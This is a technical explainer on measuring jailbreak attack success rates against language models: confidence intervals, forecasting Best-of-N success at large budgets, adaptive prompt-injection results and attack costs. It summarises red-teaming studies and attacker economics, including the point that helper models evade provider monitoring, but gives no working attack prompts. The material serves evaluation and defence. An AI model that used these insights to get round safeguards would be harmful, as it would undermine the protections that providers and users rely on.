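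A tester can get an interval for the larger population of goals by resampling the goals in the test. If the test has 100 goals, a program draws 100 of them at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the drawn goals' estimates, leaving each estimate unchanged, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is an approximate 95% confidence interval. The program should not also resample the attempts within each goal, because drawing them with replacement would bring back the shortcut's bias.

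When all goals have equal weight, dividing the standard deviation of the goals' estimates by the square root of the number of goals gives nearly the same answer. If half of 100 goals have estimates near 0% and half near 100%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the ASR@k of 50% has an interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Such intervals can be too narrow when the test has few goals.

### More goals or more attempts

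Testers with a fixed budget have to divide it between goals and attempts. Adding goals usually improves an estimate of the mean rate more than adding attempts does. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for their median model by only 14%, because about 80% of problems gave the same result on all five runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a multiple-choice exam, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. It recommends adding questions first and then new wordings of the prompt.

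Repeating runs on the same goal is worthwhile when new goals are expensive. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the best number of runs per problem was about 0.53 times the square root of the ratio of problem cost to run cost. Repetition therefore becomes worthwhile when writing and checking one problem costs as much as 3.5 runs, and five runs are best when it costs as much as 88. These figures come from programming tests at a low temperature, so jailbreak testers would need a small trial to find their own.

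Estimating ASR@k also requires at least k attempts per goal. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per goal generally can't determine the success rate beyond n attempts, even with unlimited goals. More goals make the estimates up to n more precise, but estimating beyond n requires more attempts per goal or an added assumption, such as that per-attempt success rates follow a Beta distribution across goals.

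Above that minimum, the best way to divide attempts among goals depends on how much the goals differ. Suppose a tester can make 20,000 attempts and wants to estimate ASR@100 for a population of requests. The tester could use 200 goals with 100 attempts each or 100 goals with 200 attempts each.

| How the goals differ | Standard error, 200 goals × 100 | Standard error, 100 goals × 200 |
|---|---|---|
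| Every goal has p = 0.01 | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Attacks always succeed on half the goals and never on the rest | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |

Testing more goals does little harm in the first case and helps a lot in the second. Since real requests tend to differ greatly, a tester who can easily write good new ones should probably choose more goals. A tester who cares about a few especially dangerous requests should use the attempts on those instead, because an average over 200 goals is a poor guide to any one of them.

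### What zero successes show

If no test attempt at a goal succeeds, the formula gives 0% for every k. The usual standard error is also zero because it is calculated from the observed success rate. Even so, an attacker may still be able to achieve the goal.

A better question is how large p could be without making the result surprising. A goal with per-attempt probability p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest value that the data allow at 95% confidence:

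p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 failures, p could still be about 1%, and an attacker with 100 attempts would then succeed 63% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Attempts at one goal, all failures | Highest p at 95% confidence | Highest chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
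| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

A tester who makes 100 attempts at a goal and sees no success has ruled out very little about how likely an attacker is to succeed in 100 attempts. To show that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester needs more than 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. The limits also assume that the judge catches every success.

The average over many goals is much easier to bound. Singh and Singh apply the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact binomial interval, to the number of goals without a success. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen goals and none succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper limit on ASR@100 is 3%. But a low average doesn't rule out a high risk for a particular goal. One of the 100 goals could have a 95% chance of a success within 100 attempts while the average stays below 1%.

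*Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success probability, p. The estimate starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed before the test. If the tester considered every value of p equally likely, 300 failures give an average estimate for p of 1 in 302, or 0.33%, with a 95% upper limit again close to 1%. An advantage is that the estimate is never exactly zero, but the prior can affect the result even in a very large test. Singh and Singh reanalysed public data in which Llama 3 70B made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 competitive-programming problems and never solved 87 of them. When they treated the success probabilities for those 87 problems as exactly zero, they estimated a failure rate within 1,000 attempts of 71.3%. When they used a standard prior that allows for small positive values,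 the estimate was 67.8%.

### Attackers who learn from failures

The subset formula assumes that attempts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent attempts with the same p meet this condition, but an adaptive attacker's attempts don't.

An attacker might fail ten times while working out what the model responds to, and then succeed ten times in a row. With n = 20, c = 10 and k = 5, the formula gives 98.4%, but this attacker had no success in the first five attempts. The estimate is too high because most sets of five drawn from the 20 attempts include late ones, which an attacker with a budget of five would never have reached. Comparing the success rates in the first and second halves of the attempts is a simple check for this problem.

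Stopping at the first success also invalidates the formula, even if the attacker learns nothing. Suppose p is 0.1 and the tester stops as soon as an attempt works, then enters c = 1 and the number of attempts made as n. The estimate of ASR@1 will average about 26% instead of 10%, because every batch ends with a success. Early stopping is common in jailbreak tests, and Nguyen and colleagues allow for it by defining ASR only by whether any response within the limit succeeded. That definition remains valid, but the tester can't use the counts from early stopping in the subset formula.

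For an adaptive attacker, the tester should run the whole attack, up to a limit of K attempts, and record the number of the first successful attempt. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of record for programming tasks and enters K + 1 if no attempt succeeds. A run counts as a success within k attempts if its recorded number is k or less.

For example, suppose a tester runs five sequences against one goal, with a limit of 50 attempts each. Three first succeed at attempts 3, 12 and 40, and the other two never do, so the tester records 51 for each of those two. The estimated chance of success is 20% within 5 attempts, 40% within 20 and 60% within 50. The tester then averages over goals as before. One set of sequences gives the whole curve up to K, provided the attacker doesn't plan differently for a smaller budget.

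The tester has to reset the attacker's notes, the conversation and the environment before each sequence. If lessons from one goal help with the next, the goals aren't independent, and the tester has to repeat the whole campaign. The certainty of the result depends on the number of sequences, not the number of attempts. If 20 sequences of 50 attempts all fail, that makes 1,000 failed attempts, but the chance that a new sequence succeeds could still be as high as 14%.

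This means adaptive tests require many attempts. A tester with 10,000 attempts and a limit of 100 per sequence can be sure of finishing only 100 sequences, because it's possible that none will succeed early. Cheng and colleagues reserve enough of the budget to complete every sequence they start, because if a sequence stops at attempt 60 without a success, the tester can't tell whether it would have succeeded by attempt 100.

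They also suggest a way to divide the budget when the tester wants a result for a fixed set of goals and planned runs. In their example, each of 880 programming tasks has five planned runs, but the budget covers only 1,100 runs in total. They run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any results. If two runs of the same task rarely disagree, the skipped runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much, so the interval can be narrower. When they tested this method on recorded results, the intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals remain valid when outcomes depend on one another, because the method relies on the tester's random choice of runs and not on a model of how the outcomes arose. The intervals cover only the planned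 runs, so a claim about new goals still needs the wider interval from resampling.

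## Predicting success at budgets too large to test

A script or a funded team can make thousands of attempts at each goal, but few testers can. At 10,000 attempts for each of 100 goals, a judge has to assess a million responses. Testers therefore often make about a hundred attempts per goal and forecast the results of further attempts. Singh and Singh proved that such a forecast needs an assumption that can't come from the data. The most important assumption is about the unbroken goals, those on which no attempt has succeeded yet.

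### The power law in repeated attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured success at budgets too large for most testers. The researchers sent random variations of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to eight text models, trying each request until a variation worked or they had made 10,000 attempts. For models that accept images or speech, the limit was 7,200. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With variations, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000.

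They found that −log(ASR) falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, N:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every goal, and it grows as the success rate falls. The constants a and b differ between models. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. The predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts would then be about 62%.

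Hughes and colleagues tested the formula's forecasts by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at the full budget. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). They were consistently too low for models whose final success rate was high.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of some measured curves at large N to mistakes by the judge, rather than to a limit on what the attack can achieve. The program stopped working on a request once the judge reported a success. Human reviewers later overturned some of those verdicts, but the requests had already been cut off before using all their attempts.

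### Why exponential curves average to a power law

On a single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), it drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. A power law falls far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that each request followed its own exponential curve and the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

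This happens because p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, varies enormously between goals. After k attempts, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all goals with p well above 1/k and on almost none with p well below it, so the share of goals still unbroken is close to the share with p below 1/k. If 40% of goals have p below 0.01, 20% below 0.001 and 10% below 0.0001, then roughly 40% remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. The share halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

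Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version. At large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The exponent therefore describes how many very hard goals the test set contains. For one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, no goals were hard enough to produce a power law. The attack succeeded on every goal within the budget, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

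### Forecasting from a Beta distribution

If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a small test and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method they call SABER:

1. Make n attempts at each goal and count the successes.
2. Assume that the values of p across goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When α is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, and a smaller α means more very hard goals.
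3. Estimate α and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is small, not that it is zero.
4. Combine α with the measured ASR@n to forecast the rate at a larger budget, N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The last step works because, under the Beta model, the unbroken share at large N is close to a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the share at N by the share at n cancels the constant, which is the only part that depends on β. Feng and colleagues call this version "anchored" because it starts from a measured rate.

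Suppose a tester measures an ASR@100 of 40%, so 60% of goals are unbroken. If α is 0.4, a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or 0.398. That leaves 24% unbroken, so the forecast ASR@1000 is 76%. If α is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.631 and the forecast is 62%. Solving the formula for N gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate.

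| α | Forecast ASR@1000 | Forecast ASR@10,000 | Attempts per goal to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 90% | About 50,000 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 76% | About 25 million |

In Feng and colleagues' formula, risk thus grows faster when α is larger, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly when α is small.

The fit also gives a standard error for α, which the tester can use to calculate a range for the forecast. If α is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, its 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.4, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 62% to 76%. This range treats the measured ASR@100 as exact. If the goals are a sample from a larger population, ASR@100 has its own error, and at α = 0.3 about half of that error carries over to the forecast.

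Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges, for 12 combinations in all. Using 100 attempts per goal, they forecast ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 1.25, but the 12 results in its main table average 1.66.) The baseline, the shortcut that puts c/n into the single-goal formula, had an error of 12.04 points, largely because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible.

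The true rate was above 87% in ten of the 12 combinations, so a forecast had little room to be too high. Nine of the forecasts were too low. The largest error was 6 points, where the method predicted 83% and the attack reached 89%. Smaller test sets made the forecasts only moderately less accurate, with the average error rising from about 1.7 points with all 159 goals to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

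The best attack depended on the budget, as in the comparison by He and colleagues. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that made random changes to the text had a lower success rate in a single attempt than an attack that used a specially trained model to write additions to the request. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher success rate. At 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the trained model's additions, according to one of the judges.

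*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same kind of Beta model to jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems, using existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. The model forecast better than a line fitted to the success curve. Every point on such a curve comes from the same attempts, so a line fit counts the same evidence many times. The line tested in the paper, fitted to the logarithm of the success rate, also often predicted rates above 100%. The formula from Hughes and colleagues can't predict rates above 100%, but it also counts the same evidence many times.

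Kazdan and colleagues also propose spending more attempts on hard goals. A forecast for 1,000 attempts barely changes whether an easy goal has a p of 0.25 or 0.75. Their program therefore gives each new attempt to the goal with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties in favour of the goal with the fewest attempts. This helped most in simulations with many easy goals and a few very hard ones, though the benefit was difficult to isolate in the real data. Maximum likelihood can handle the unequal numbers of attempts, but the test may no longer provide an ASR@n at a useful n. If it doesn't, the tester has to forecast from α and β together.

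### Whether the exponent stays fixed

The Beta model assumes that α stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes. Two other accounts from 2026 predict, for different reasons, that the success rate eventually rises faster than it would with a constant α.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests to which an attack program had added optimized text. For the plain requests, the unbroken share fell as a power of the number of attempts. With the added text, the results for weaker models fitted a formula with an extra exponential factor:

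unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The power-law term dominates at first, then the exponential term does once k passes about 1/μ. Halder and colleagues call this a polynomial–exponential crossover. In their model, it happens when p has a minimum above zero. If even the hardest goals have a p of 0.001, μ is about 0.001, and the unbroken share collapses after the first few thousand attempts. In attack tests, the results for Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from the power law, while those for a stronger GPT model stayed close to it.

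*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there was never a clean power law. It borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glasses, in which a response has to cross a barrier to become harmful. The barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, so the logarithm of p approximately does too, which makes p approximately log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with p extremely close to 0 than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as the attacker makes more attempts. In an attack on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, Biroli measured an exponent of 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A rising exponent might also explain why forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues tended to be too low.

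Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test set. Any finite list of achievable goals has a hardest one, and once the attacker has achieved the others, the average follows that goal's exponential curve. When Biroli drew random subsets from 400 requests, the crossover came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

The accounts can give very different predictions from the same test result. In the table, ASR@100 is 40% and the exponent starts at 0.4. In the second row, the exponent rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in attempts, about as much as Biroli measured between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

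| Assumption | ASR@1000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent (Feng and colleagues) | 76% | 90% |
| Rising exponent (Biroli) | 82% | 97% |
| Crossover, with p at least 0.001 on every goal (Halder and colleagues) | 90% | Over 99.99% |

Biroli also compared the trap model's forecasts with the Beta model's, fitting both to 100 variations of each request and predicting the result of up to 10,000. With the main judge, the trap model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. If 2% of goals are really unbroken, even a factor of 1.9 changes the forecast by only one or two percentage points.

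Fitting the trap model also takes many responses. Biroli drew 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, more than the 10,000 in the attack being predicted. The experiment supports a rising exponent, but it doesn't show that a tester with 100 responses per goal could forecast as well.

Errors by the automated judge make the crossover harder to interpret. When Biroli checked responses from a smaller Qwen model by hand, only 14% of those the main judge had flagged were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, this judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses. Errors at that rate set a minimum for the measured p, so every request will appear to be broken within a few hundred attempts, and the curve will turn exponential even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Halder and colleagues also used an automated judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, so false positives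 may have contributed to their crossover too.

Both accounts could be right about their own data. Biroli's experiments used random variations, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step, such as those Halder and colleagues used. A decisive test would run these step-by-step attacks on thousands of goals, with at least 10,000 attempts at each, and have people check the successes on the hardest goals. As testers add goals, the break will stay at about the same number of attempts if p has a real floor, but move to larger budgets if the crossover comes from the finite list. The results before the break would show whether the exponent rises.

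If a tester cares only about a fixed list of goals and the judge is right, the exponential ending is real, whatever its cause. It is misleading only when the list represents a larger population of goals, because some of those may be harder than any on the list.

### Using a forecast

The published tests support forecasts to about ten times the tested budget. Hughes and colleagues forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, and Feng and colleagues from 100 to 1,000, with average errors of a few points. Biroli's comparison shows that the choice of forecasting model matters more at a hundred times the tested budget. A tester who needs a forecast that far out should calculate it under at least two assumptions and report the range.

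Forecasting risk across a larger number of different requests is a separate problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts the worst request in a large deployment from how quickly the highest values of p grow as more requests are sampled. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to investigate a risk, but it means a forecast of 1% could reflect a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

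Testers can check a forecasting method on data they already have. With 100 attempts per goal, they can fit the model to the first ten, forecast ASR@100 and compare it with the measured rate. They can also fit the model to half of the goals and predict the other half, which shows whether the result depends on a few unusual requests. A method should pass these checks, but passing doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts at larger budgets. On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli found that the Beta model and the trap model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only after that. A stronger check is to attack a random sample of goals with the full budget. Attacking 20 goals 10,000 times each takes 200,000 attempts, a fifth of the number needed to test all 100.

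The anchored formula can hide a bad fit, because it passes through the measured ASR@n whatever the value of α. Before using it, testers should calculate ASR@n from α and β alone and compare the result with the measured value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made this comparison with a Beta model that also allowed for impossible goals. For one AI model, the fit gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, but they had measured 67.0%. Even its forecast for 1,000 attempts, 64.5%, was below the rate measured at 100. The attack had achieved some goals on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, a pattern that they say a single Beta distribution can't represent. Their fitting method, which was simpler than maximum likelihood, may have worsened the mismatch, but they were right to discard the forecast.

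Some goals may have a p of exactly zero, for example because a filter blocks every version of the request. The ordinary Beta model has no such goals, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that sets aside a share of impossible goals and applies the Beta distribution to the rest. Suppose that 30% of goals are impossible, ASR@100 is 40%, and α is 0.4 for the remaining goals. The forecast is then 58% for 1,000 attempts and 65% for 10,000, compared with 76% and 90% under the ordinary model, and it can never exceed 70%.

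A small test can't show how many goals are impossible for an attacker to achieve. Extra attempts on the goals not yet achieved help, but even large tests leave some doubt. When Biroli counted only responses that two judges both considered harmful, 43 of the 400 requests to Qwen2.5 7B had no success in 10,000 attempts. Testers can report one forecast that assumes all the remaining goals are impossible and another that assumes they are all possible.

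Each fit applies to one attack, one system, one judge and one set of goals. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β are not universal constants and may change with any of these. Changing only the judge can change the fit. In Biroli's data from the smaller Qwen model, one judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe and another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. Adding a filter to the system changes p, and removing the hardest requests from the test set raises α even if the model stays the same.

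The forecasts also require p to stay fixed from one attempt to the next, so they don't cover adaptive attackers, as Kazdan and colleagues point out. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injection against AI agents that browse the web. The original injections, sent once and unchanged, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

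Repetition alone can't account for most of that increase. If the attempts had been independent, the mean p of 0.49% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have produced an ASR@64 of at most 27%, and that much only if every task had the same p. The measured rate was 65%. The static results also put the models in the wrong order. The attack success rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was about four times GPT-5.5's with the unchanged injections, but less than half of GPT-5.5's with the adaptive attacker.

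## Counting what an attack costs

ASR@k counts every attempt equally, regardless of the resources it takes. One attempt may be a single message that a script sends for a fraction of a cent, while another may follow hours of optimization on the attacker's own hardware or an afternoon of an expert's work. Two attacks that both succeed on half of the goals within ten attempts can therefore differ greatly in who could carry them out. To find out who could carry out an attack, a tester has to measure the resources it used as well as how often it worked. Researchers disagree about whether to count calls to the target model, computation, money or hours of human work, and the choice can change which attack appears to need the fewest resources.

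### The work factor

Computer security researchers have long described a system's strength by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. Anyone could in principle break a modern cipher by trying every key, but nobody has enough computers to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), took the idea from physical security and thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. An attacker who finds a bug in the software around a cipher doesn't have to try the keys, so the obvious attack can take far more effort than the easiest one.

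*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the "cost to break" a system as what the attacker with the cheapest method should expect to spend on finding and using a weakness. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided, according to a footnote, that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

Schechter proposes measuring the cost to break by offering rewards. If someone sells a working exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To get a lower limit, a developer offers $5,000 for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop. This works less well for language models. A developer can usually fix a software bug completely, but retraining a model against one jailbreak may leave many variants working, so the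 reports may never stop. Any cost that testers measure is then only an upper limit, because someone else may know a cheaper attack.

### Target calls

In the comparison of 11 attacks described in the second section, He and colleagues counted every response that the target generated as a separate call, including refusals and blocked answers. The ranking of the attacks depended on how many calls each could make, even when results were averaged over five target models. One attack, in which a helper model rewrites the prompt after each reply, ranked last of eight at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

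Counting calls to the attacker's helper model separately reveals a trade-off between helper calls and target calls. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one attack reached a 60% success rate with a single target call per request, but it made about 17 helper calls first. The rewriting attack needed a limit of 13 target calls and averaged about 7 helper calls. Reaching a 90% success rate took either 4 target calls with 30 helper calls or 82 target calls with 20 helper calls. Someone attacking a provider's API would probably prefer the options with few target calls, because the provider can monitor target calls but can't see a helper model on the attacker's own computer.

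Some costs appear in neither count. The 17 helper calls exclude calls to a separate filter model that checks each rewrite. One set of eight fixed templates, which needs no helper model, succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average, the second-highest rate of any attack, but neither count includes the hours people spent writing the templates. He and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this work, along with response length and API prices.

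In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) adjust the success rate for the number of calls to the target. A success on the first call scores 1, and a success after K further calls scores 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)², where N is the maximum value of K, so the slowest possible success still scores 0.8. They average these scores over all requests, counting failures as zero, and report the result next to the ordinary ASR.

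The discount is hard to interpret. For the rewriting attack, it lowered the success rate from 60% to 48% on one model, 31% to 24.8% on another and 17% to 13.6% on a third. Each discounted rate is exactly four fifths of the original, so every success must have received the maximum penalty. The attack apparently ran all 20 rounds each time, in which case the discounted rate adds no information.

Menon and Cheng justify the penalty by the risk of detection but don't derive its size from that risk. If every extra call had a 5% chance of triggering a ban, an attacker would make 19 of them without a ban only 38% of the time, so a success on the twentieth call should score about 0.38 instead of 0.8. They also penalize an attack that needs the model's parameters, but an attacker who has the parameters can run the search on a private copy, where the provider can't detect it.

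### Computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. Processing or generating text takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs. Generating a 250-token response with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 4 trillion operations, or 4 teraFLOPs.

The study compared three kinds of attack on ten open models, allowing up to ten steps per request. One attack chose among fixed templates, one had a helper model rewrite the prompt, and one used the target's parameters to optimize text added to the request. The optimizing attack tested 128 candidate texts in each step, so each judged response required well over a hundred passes through the model.

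For each attack and model, they plotted the success rate against the average computation used per request. They summarize the curve in two ways:

- **Compute to 50% risk** is the average computation per request at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far.
- **Average efficiency** is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. It starts from the area under the curve, so it also covers attacks that never reach 50%. (The formula in the paper gives an average success rate, while the results are in risk per teraFLOP, so the published values seem to include a further division by computation.)

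These measures show differences that don't appear in the ASR. Against a version of the open model Tulu 3 8B without safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, but the optimizing attack needed 59 teraFLOPs per request to reach 50% risk, while the templates needed 9. After the first stage of further training, neither the optimizing attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50% risk, but the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient.

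The computation needed for an attack also varied by type of request within one model. For a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, reaching 50% risk with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. An average over all requests would overstate the computation needed to misuse this model for cybercrime.

A larger model can look more robust on this scale because it takes more computation to run. The optimizing attack needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each attack step takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model's size rather than from better resistance.

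With templates, the increase was only 2.8-fold, partly because the totals include the judge. Reaching 50% risk on the smallest model took 8.2 teraFLOPs, but generating even ten of its responses would take only about 3, so most of the total must have come from the judge, which had 8 billion parameters. An attacker who reads the responses personally doesn't need a judge.

### Choosing between calls and computation

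Ehghaghi et al. prefer FLOPs because they put every part of an attack on one scale and don't depend on the hardware. Anyone who knows the hardware and its price can convert them into GPU-hours or dollars. He et al. object that outsiders usually can't calculate the FLOPs a closed model uses. They also argue that a single total hides the important difference between calls to a monitored target, which expose the attacker, and local computation, which doesn't.

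The better unit is the resource the attacker runs out of first. For an attack on a closed model, that is usually calls to the target model, since the provider runs the model and can ban the account. For an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, the natural limit is computation. Some attackers use an open model to find an attack and then try it on a closed one, so a tester should report both the computation used in the search and the number of target calls made in the final attack.

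More computation doesn't always help such an attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized attack text on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried it on Qwen3 8B, which they treated as closed. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at 15%.

Computation may also cost too little to deter attackers. The optimizing attack took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, with ten steps each. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, for example, that is at most 10 cents per request. The need for the model's parameters and technical skill is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of computation.

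### Money and expert hours

An attack's cost in money can combine computation, API fees, accounts and wages in one figure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the price of a "universal" jailbreak in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. They defined this as a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A program combined known techniques at random, tried each combination on a few requests, and tested the promising ones on more.

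Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could give only a statistical lower limit on the cost for those two. The estimates varied by more than a factor of 100 across models.

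These prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the work of collecting and adapting 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues therefore describe them as a relative comparison for attackers without the tools. A dollar figure also changes when a provider changes its API prices, even if its safeguards stay the same. The figure also understates the difficulty for someone who has the money but can't open enough accounts to spend it.

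Combinations chosen by experts were universal far more often than those found by random search. Against Grok, 385 out of 500 were universal (77%, compared with 6% for random search), and against Gemini, 231 out of 500 were (46%, compared with 2%). An expert would need to try about two combinations to find one that works on Gemini, while random search would need about 56. The $278 covers only the random search, so it doesn't show whether hiring an expert would be cheaper.

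Expert hours are the natural unit for attacks that people develop by hand, but a specialist may do in an hour what a beginner can't do in a month. The specialist may also have done much of the work earlier, on other models, before testers began counting hours. Testers should record who did the work, what experience and tools they had, and whether they had attacked similar systems before. Converting the hours into wages makes them comparable with other costs, but it overstates the barrier for hobbyists, who don't charge for their time.

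### When a rational attacker gives up

Costs can also determine k. An attacker who wants a profit should continue as long as the next attempt is worth more than it costs. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) applies the same rule to a thief who robs one organisation after another. An attacker who makes repeated attempts at one goal also has to learn from failure, because each refusal is evidence that the goal is hard.

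Suppose a success is worth $10 and an attempt costs $0.05. The attacker breaks even when the chance of success is 0.05/10, or 0.5%. Suppose also that p varies across goals according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, like those fitted to test data in the previous section. The attacker knows this distribution but not the value of p for the chosen goal.

Before the first attempt, the expected chance of success is the mean of the distribution:

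α / (α + β) = 0.4 / 4.4 = 9.1%

Each failure adds 1 to β, so after m failures the expected chance is

0.4 / (4.4 + m)

The next attempt's chance of success is 7.4% after one failure and 2.8% after ten. After 75 failures it is 0.504%, so another attempt is still just worthwhile. After 76 it is 0.498%, and the attacker stops. Each further failure would lower the chance again, so later attempts would not be worthwhile either.

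This attacker makes up to 76 attempts and succeeds on about 71% of goals, which is ASR@76 under this distribution. A tester who measured only ASR@1 would report 9%.

For any value V and price c, the attacker stops once the number of failures reaches

αV/c − (α + β)

Only the ratio of value to price matters, so a tenfold increase in value has the same effect on k as a tenfold fall in price. The table keeps the price at $0.05.

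| Value of a success | Failures before giving up | Share of goals achieved | Average spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 | 25% | $0.70 |
| $10 | 76 | 71% | $2.34 |
| $100 | 796 | 88% | $8.47 |

If a success is worth $10, raising the price per attempt to $0.50 also reduces k to 4, and lowering it to half a cent raises k to 796. When V/c is large, the attacker will lose at most about α times the value of a goal, or roughly $4 for a $10 goal, and the price determines how many attempts that money buys.

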